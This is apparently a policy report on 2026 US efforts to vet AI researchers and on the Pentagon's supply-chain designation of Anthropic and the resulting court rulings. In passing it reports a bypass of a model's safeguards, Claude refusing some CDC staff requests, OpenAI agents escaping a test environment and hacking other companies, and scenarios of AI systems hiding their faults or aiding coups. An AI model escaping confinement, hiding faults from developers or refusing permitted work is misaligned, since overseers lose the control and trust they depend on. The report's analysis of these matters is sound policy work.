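In his June 5 memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. Their help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats, and testing defenses together. Trump did not specify which staff the government would check, by what standard, or whether they could appeal.

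The agencies had 120 days, until October 3. It is unclear whether any was vetting company staff by then. Companies can decline the offer, but government suppliers may hesitate to do so because Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policies.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep sensitive information about an employee to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid the problem with California's law, but an employee could then lose access to their work without ever learning why. The memorandum does not include the kind of hearing for AI researchers that a contractor's employee can get in a clearance case.

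### The June 12 export-control letter

Export law gives the government a much stronger tool. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. If a company would need a license to send a chip design to India, it also needs one to show the design to an Indian engineer in California. The rule does not cover permanent residents or people with refugee status. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under it for decades.

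On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that extended this idea to the use of an AI model. Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered its foreign employees. The company could not separate its customers by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for all of them.

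Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from finding flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

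The government's worry had some basis, since Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities. Its legal argument was much weaker. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several novelties:

- The department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves.
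- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions since 2009, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
- It relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department often sends companies such private letters about sales to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

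On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos but kept the restriction on Fable. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

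The letter affected foreign employees much as a suspended clearance would, cutting off their access to the company's newest models without any finding about them as individuals. Lutnick restricted access by nationality, not opinion, so the letter did not punish employees for dissent. However, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led some observers to suspect that officials had singled out the company. The letter took effect within hours, whereas imposing a clearance requirement on the same staff would have taken months.

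### The case for government vetting

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to develop it. They can run it in secret and remove its safeguards with further training, and the company has no way to recover the copy. If the model is good at finding unknown flaws in software, a hostile government could use it to attack the country where it was built. The risk of serious harm that can't be undone also supports the rule that doubt counts against an applicant for a security clearance.

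Locks and passwords give little protection against an employee who is supposed to have access. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit China. A foreign intelligence service can place an agent in a company or recruit someone who already works there, perhaps by threatening relatives in their home country. A government agency with sources abroad has some chance of detecting either, while a company's personnel office has very little.

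Companies also have a commercial reason to do too little about security. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI staff began warning their leaders about lax security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says that it stores model weights and much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that it invests heavily in security.

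Even a conscientious company would probably spend less on security than the public would want. If China stole a model, the company would lose some of its lead, but the theft would also harm everyone whose hospital or power grid became easier to attack. This is the best reason for the government to set a standard instead of leaving each company to choose its own.

Vetting would not stop every theft. In July 2026 three researchers at a security firm, Hacktron AI, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the company's code repository. In October another firm said it had hacked into Anthropic's internal messages. Neither firm needed an insider. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If it is doing so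 by hacking, clearances for researchers would do little to stop it.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he wrapped an audio recorder in toilet paper and hid it behind a television in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. OpenAI fired him, and on November 6 he pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications.

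The reported charge is eavesdropping, not theft of model weights, and nobody has shown that a government was behind the device. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not call it state-sponsored.

If the allegations are true, a background check might still have missed him. Regular contact with a foreign royal would raise concern under the guideline on foreign influence, but only if the contact had begun before the check or he had reported it. Continuous vetting would seldom pick up private conversations. OpenAI might have learned more by reviewing what its employees asked its internal AI tools, which it can do without the government's help.

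Alfozan was a permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so the deemed-export rule would not ordinarily have applied to him. A clearance requirement would have excluded him and every other non-citizen in the same kind of job, even if no one suspected them of anything.

### Whom each proposal would reach

The most sweeping proposal came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after a hacker got into the company's messages. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He has said the memo was one of the reasons, but the company says his security warnings did not lead to his dismissal.

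That June, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he predicted that the government would take charge of developing superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, where they would need clearances, accept constant monitoring, and know only what their own work required. He compared the companies' likely role to that of defense contractors. By December 2026 the government had set up nothing like this, and Anthropic had just gone public.

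*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes leaving AI companies in private hands and regulating each model according to its danger. Developers of low-risk models would face almost no new rules, while staff working on high-risk models would need federal vetting, a clearance, and continuous security training. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, would classify models as high-risk based on abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making. Companies now sell models that work on their own for hours, so a threshold based on autonomy could cover almost everyone developing new models at the leading companies.

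Other plans base security requirements on a person's access instead of on the model. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the highest of five security levels, which would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers. Personnel security is one part of the program, alongside hardware, software and building security. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a separate group, has proposed a standard under which vetting and monitoring become stricter as access increases.

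Khawam and Schnabel's plan is more specific about who would face which checks. It is mainly for foreign employees, and the company would run it with help from the government:

- Most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists.
- People who use unreleased models, or who test models for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would face a review of their foreign travel, contacts and business ties.
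- The few people who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest checks. Companies could adapt the government's clearance guidelines for them and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

| Design | Who would need approval | Who would decide | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's state project | The whole core research team | The government | Ineligible under current clearance rules |
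| Arnold's tiers | Everyone working on high-risk models | The government | Ineligible under current clearance rules |
| Khawam and Schnabel's tiers | Mainly foreign staff, with checks that depend on access | The company, with government advice | Eligible, though some would need an export license |
| The June 12 letter | Every foreign person using either model | The Commerce Department | Barred without a license |

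Vetting is easiest to justify for the narrowest group, people who can move the weights, because the group is small and a single dishonest member could do enormous damage. The middle group, people who use unreleased models, could be much larger than it sounds. If engineers routinely use these models to write code, vetting everyone in this group would cover most of a company's technical staff.

Vetting the people who run weapons-related tests has a different drawback. The tests might produce information that helps someone build a weapon, so the government has good reason to care who sees the results. But these employees are among the first to learn that a model is dangerous, and a company or government that could remove them would have some power over who warns others.

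### The cost of excluding foreign researchers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Khawam and Schnabel cite this figure and note that no comparable numbers are public for individual companies. A clearance requirement would exclude a smaller share, because many immigrants have become citizens and some Americans studied abroad. If half of that 70% were citizens, the requirement would still exclude about a third of the country's leading researchers.

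Many of the others could work elsewhere. China recruits AI researchers from abroad through state programs, and one survey found that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree there. The United States lost Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket engineer, to China after withdrawing his clearance. One case is not enough to predict what hundreds of AI researchers would do, but excluding them to protect American technology could send some of their expertise to the country's main competitor.

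Still, there is political pressure for tighter limits. After Alfozan's arrest, the chair of Humans First, which campaigns for stricter AI oversight, called the lack of federal safeguards at AI companies a national security threat. According to Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that administration officials had considered, before the June letter, barring foreign employees from frontier models. They left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

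A clearance requirement would burden citizens too. LawAI puts the price of a first Top Secret clearance at a little over $5,000, so clearing 4,000 people would cost about $20 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. The wait would be a bigger problem, because a researcher who spent a year waiting for approval could miss the development of several models. LawAI also warns that strict standards on past drug use could disqualify or discourage people in Silicon Valley, and that agencies apply those standards inconsistently.

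Khawam and Schnabel's plan would avoid most of these losses, since foreign employees could keep working unless their own contacts or conduct raised a concern. But it would still treat Chinese nationals differently. Ordinary export rules let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a license, but they have no comparable exception for China. Separate rules for military technology are stricter and set a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect that companies may have to exclude Chinese researchers from some weapons-related tests, regardless of their individual vetting results.

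## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By the time the export-control letter reached the company in June, it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. A supply-chain designation applies to a company and its products under procurement law, and does not by itself revoke anyone's clearance. But Hegseth had applied a security label to an AI developer that objected to the government's plans, and the courts had to decide whether he did so because of the objection.

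No American company had publicly received the label before, according to CGTN (2026). Lawfare found only one earlier public use of the laws behind it.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks a target by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes officials as little bothered by these limits at first. After 18 months of vetting, they gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

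That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. He also argued publicly for limits in a long essay in January 2026 and a newspaper interview in February.

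On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would mean declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

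The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

The formal letters that followed were narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only to their use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth had signed two letters under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

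The older law protects the military's national security systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged the letter issued under that law in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

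### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in her case in March. On August 27 she ruled that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, relying mainly on officials' own written statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which are complaints about the company's attitude and speech and don't support a suspicion of sabotage.

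Even better evidence came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. It was the government's only written rationale, and he finished it three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael cited Anthropic's public criticism as a reason for the security finding, writing that the company had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

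The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, and Lin was not persuaded. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, so she thought signing it would not have saved the company. This point is weaker than the memo, because the refusal itself could have made officials doubt what Anthropic would do later.

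Officials' conduct also suggested that they did not fear sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, saying "we are very close here." Within weeks, the government and Anthropic were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

Lin found two other violations. The government had imposed what amounted to a permanent ban without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and a supplier that insists on its terms is not an "adversary" under the older law. The Pentagon had also skipped a risk assessment that its own regulations require from its intelligence chief.

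Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Anthropic's products by lawful means (National Law Review, 2026). Lin did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. She protected Amodei's right to explain his refusal in public, which may not be the same as a right to refuse without penalty.

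### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Katsas read it as covering any deliberate change to how a product works, whether or not the supplier means harm. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would train in more refusals. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law, which is about hostile suppliers.

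The two courts could therefore both be right about the statutes, but they disagreed outright about the First Amendment. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's explanation, which uses mostly the same evidence as Lin's.

| Evidence | Judge Lin | The appeals court majority |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in 2024 and 2025 | The Pentagon had lived with the restrictions, so they alone did not cause the ban | Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout, so its campaigning did not cause the ban |
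| The date of the announcement | It came the day after Amodei's public criticism | It came on the deadline, after Amodei's final refusal |
| Hegseth's post | He attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology | He demanded full access and objected to a "veto power" |
| Talks after Amodei spoke publicly | Officials pursued a deal and a public punishment at the same time | Officials kept negotiating, so his January essay had not provoked them |

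The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a refusal and a criticism. The courts also applied different tests. The appeals court required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Under Lin's test, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed harsher measures, namely Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempted boycott.

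This difference matters for deciding whether the government punished dissent. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had published nothing, because he would not accept a term it insisted on. The contract dispute explains far less well why Hegseth told defense contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, since it gave him no reason to care whether an aircraft manufacturer used Claude for work unrelated to defense. That order looks like punishment, and Michael's remark about the press suggests that annoyance at the publicity affected the formal designation too.

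The majority also excused the lack of warning. The 2018 act normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but allows both to be delayed if the need is urgent. The majority thought a chance to respond afterward was enough. Anthropic responded, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

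### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. On the majority's reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms officials disliked. She had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She did not decide the First Amendment question because she thought Anthropic should win without it.

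Her warning seems justified. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a company that rents out software could count as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off customers who don't pay, because it could then "deny" the government the use of a product. So could a company that sends out routine updates. If nearly every software supplier meets the definition, officials can choose which ones to designate and could easily choose a critic.

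On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic as complaining that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against ordinary contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

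The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are limited evidence, though the dissent also improves Anthropic's chances. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

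### Whether Anthropic could influence a deployed model

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. This would have been a strong reason for the designation if true, but Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement first.

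The government then changed its argument. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* describes the new claim that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future Claude before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them. This worry is more serious, because testers can try only some of the situations in which a model will be used, and a refusal might first appear in combat. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the worry applied specially to Anthropic only because officials did not trust the company.

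They pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one Anthropic makes for national security work. Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael said an Anthropic executive later raised questions with another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The majority thought these incidents gave officials reasonable grounds for doubt, while Lin saw no sign of sabotage in them. Both readings are fair, because a supplier can be unreliable for a military customer without being hostile to it.

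### The government's case

The Pentagon's best argument, which has little to do with sabotage, is that an army plans around its equipment. If a supplier may object to some uses, commanders have to wonder in each new operation whether it will. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If he remembered correctly, no military could have accepted that condition.

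Another argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but cannot remove Amodei. Todd Blanche, then the acting Attorney General, said after an early ruling that operational control belonged to the commander in chief, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts may review security claims and that companies may criticize the government or decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. The judges in Washington had shown similar concern in April, when they refused to suspend the designation. They were reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

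All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The majority added that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing its uses of Claude system by system, which would have been slow and expensive. That supports removing Claude quickly, including from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't support Trump's order to civilian agencies that had no weapons.

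### The June memorandum and other companies

In the June 5 memorandum that offered AI companies help with vetting, Trump also turned the Pentagon's position into a general rule for national security agencies. They must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, explain that companies must also be unable to disable, degrade or significantly change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. (Vinh Nguyen is the former NSA data scientist whose clearance Gabbard revoked.)

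Losing a contract is a milder penalty than a designation because it doesn't accuse the company of being a security threat, and the company knows the rule before it signs. The provision also concerns what a company restricts, so a chief executive who accepts the terms can still criticize them. But a company that objects by restricting a use, which would actually stop that use, risks losing the contract. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides what AI may lawfully do, and wants Congress to settle that question. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

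More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the government could treat them the same way, without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the risks of AI among the people who understand it best.

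These groups had taken Anthropic's side, and their warnings were mostly predictions. None of their evidence shows an AI company withholding an objection it would otherwise have made. Still, companies had a clear incentive to stay quiet. Hegseth had told Amodei that plenty of other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban.

Anthropic could afford to hold out. The appeals court noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, although Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller firm that depended on military contracts might not have survived long enough to win in California.

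## Could clearances for AI researchers silence dissent: the argument step by step

Anthropic could afford to fight a government security label in two courts. Few of its researchers could do that alone, and officials could put pressure on them one at a time if their jobs required clearances. The argument that such a requirement could silence dissent has five premises:

1. A security clearance becomes a condition of frontier AI work.
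2. Officials can withdraw a clearance because of a person's opinions.
3. Secrecy hides the reason for the withdrawal and the dispute behind it.
4. Courts and appeal panels act too late to affect the decision in dispute.
5. Removing some critics, or making others afraid, stops warnings.

The argument fails if few AI researchers need clearances, if officials never withdraw them over opinions, or if critics speak up anyway. It could still hold without secrecy or slow remedies, but both would make the silence harder to notice and correct. Most writers who have made or disputed parts of the argument were discussing secret or centralized AI projects, so applying their work to clearances takes some inference.

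The kind of dissent also matters. Some researchers warn that a system is unsafe, while others refuse to build something the government wants, such as an autonomous weapon. A government has little legitimate reason to remove researchers for warnings, since it needs to know whether its systems work. It has a better case for removing those who refuse, because a refusal can leave the work undone.

### Will the work require a clearance?

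Fear of espionage is the most likely reason the government would require clearances for AI researchers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI development, asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company in the country. It also cites a congressional advisory commission's recommendation of a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Officials who accept the claim about China could extend the existing clearance system to these companies.

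Requiring clearances for everyone would have a serious drawback, since non-citizens generally cannot hold them, as LawAI notes. President Trump has also avoided compulsory controls on models. His June 2026 order on AI security disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", although that wording does not cover staff vetting.

It therefore seems unlikely that all frontier AI researchers will need clearances soon. A requirement limited to the few people who can copy a model's weights or who test it for weapons-related abilities is much more plausible, and it would be enough for the argument if it covered the people who test for danger.

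### Would officials withdraw one over an opinion?

When the White House first threatened its critics' clearances, the Federation of American Scientists (2018) concluded that a president probably had the authority to revoke clearances as punishment for criticism, but shouldn't have it. Presidents and their appointees have since used that power repeatedly. Less prominent people have also lost clearances after raising complaints. *Revoking clearances on a whim hurts whistleblowers and the rest of us*, from the watchdog group POGO, describes the case of Lt. Col. Jason Amerine, a decorated Army officer. The government withdrew his clearance during an investigation that followed his disclosures to Congress and that POGO considers retaliatory.

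But these cases are a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary engineer, because many of the people Trump and Gabbard named were famous or retired. The former defense intelligence official who wrote about his own clearance in The Cipher Brief wondered whether he would lose an advisory post over his comments, but he thought the ordinary process worked because it had professionals and standards. An adjudicator who has never heard of a dispute over an AI model has no reason to take sides in it.

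AI researchers would be easy targets for an official who wanted to take sides. Many have foreign co-authors, friends at rival companies and regular contact with outside safety groups. Under the guidelines, an official could open a case over any of these without mentioning the researcher's opinions. Whether anyone did would depend on how much the researcher's objections annoyed the people in charge.

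### What secrecy would hide

A dispute about whether a model is safe usually depends on test results and records of what the model did. If the government classifies them, a researcher who loses her clearance can tell the public that she disagreed with a decision but cannot show why she was right.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how dissent could be silenced in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months, for fear of competitors and public backlash. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system could be trusted. The company would tell the White House early, so that the president would see any whistleblower as a traitor. Officials could then help suppress a warning, or discredit it if it got out.

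Kokotajlo says he is not confident in this prediction. He recommends that companies publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to it, and let employees criticize the reasoning in public without prior approval. He thinks this would reveal little to China, which will probably learn most of it by spying anyway.

The government already keeps one safety standard secret. In the June order, Trump asked AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these tests by the start of August, but the White House still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose which companies took part.

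De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that the administration reportedly told its AI testing center to stop publishing assessments of models. She accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review, how long each review lasts, and how it ends. Without that information, an employee who thought the government had passed a dangerous model could not point to the standard it had failed to apply.

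The framework is voluntary and concerns models, so it does not restrict what employees may say. Much AI research is also unclassified, and holding a clearance does not make everything a person knows classified. Today the companies' own commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to warnings than classification. This premise would be much stronger if the government classified safety tests or took over the research.

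### Whether help would come in time

Mark Zaid, the whistleblowers' lawyer, waited ten months to get his access back, even though officials had skipped the normal process, which helped his case. A company can decide within a few weeks whether to release a model. If officials suspended a researcher's clearance at the start of those weeks, she could win her case and still return after the public had been using the model for most of a year.

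Courts sometimes move faster. Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's main measures against Anthropic within about a month. A release is also partly reversible if the company keeps the model on its own computers. In June, Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the government's letter. A late ruling could still help if the model's flaws were limited and users could report them.

A researcher's objection would come too late for a model whose weights the company had published, because nobody could recall the copies. Kokotajlo worries about a worse case, in which a highly capable system works to stop its developers from noticing and fixing its faults. If he is right, an objection might be useful only before the system gets wide access to the company's computers.

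### Whether warnings would stop

Studies of professors in the 1950s and economists in 2025 suggest that threats to people's livelihoods make some of them more careful, but far from all. Losing a job can also free someone to speak. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed with him.

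Complete silence is therefore very unlikely. But a former employee no longer sees the newest models, and her warnings become less specific as her knowledge goes out of date. A company's leaders can learn more from someone who has just seen a test go wrong and can show them the record. The argument requires only that fewer such warnings reach decision-makers in time. That seems likely if a few colleagues have just lost their access, though nobody has measured the effect among AI researchers.

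### What has changed since 1954

Oppenheimer's opponents could shut him out of nuclear weapons work through the Atomic Energy Commission alone, because it controlled the field. AI researchers have several possible employers competing hard for them. In January 2026, three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines, an AI startup, went back to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) treated a prominent researcher's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic as a sign that Google was falling behind. A company that drives out a respected critic may therefore lose an expert to a competitor.

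AI companies can also sue the government, and Anthropic has, but over its own losses. When Trump suspended the clearances of SentinelOne's staff, the company promised to cooperate. An AI company negotiating a large Pentagon contract might prefer to give three employees with suspended clearances other work rather than sue.

The clearest difference is how openly AI researchers now state their fears. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, counted 1,324 names by early August, among them Anthropic's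 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies.

Oppenheimer's committee gave its advice on the hydrogen bomb in secret, so nothing comparable existed in 1949. But an employee took little risk by signing a statement that her boss had signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also saying that companies might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). And the signers were asking the government for help rather than opposing one of its plans. Even so, a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names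 from the public.

Classifying the research would weaken each of these protections. Researchers could still sign general statements but could not publish the evidence that worried them. Changing employers would help only if the new job did not require the same clearance. A company's lawyers might not be allowed to see the documents they needed for a lawsuit.

Automation could also reduce researchers' bargaining power. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that AI systems may eventually replace the people who develop AI. Senior leaders could then be the only humans with access to the most capable models. Officials would lose much less by suspending a researcher whose work a machine could do.

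### OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers

Employers can already silence their staff without the government's help. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. If companies can do this with a contract and a threat of dismissal, clearances might make little difference.

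OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026 is the best recent test of this objection. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper about catching signs of misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. In 2026 they objected to new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

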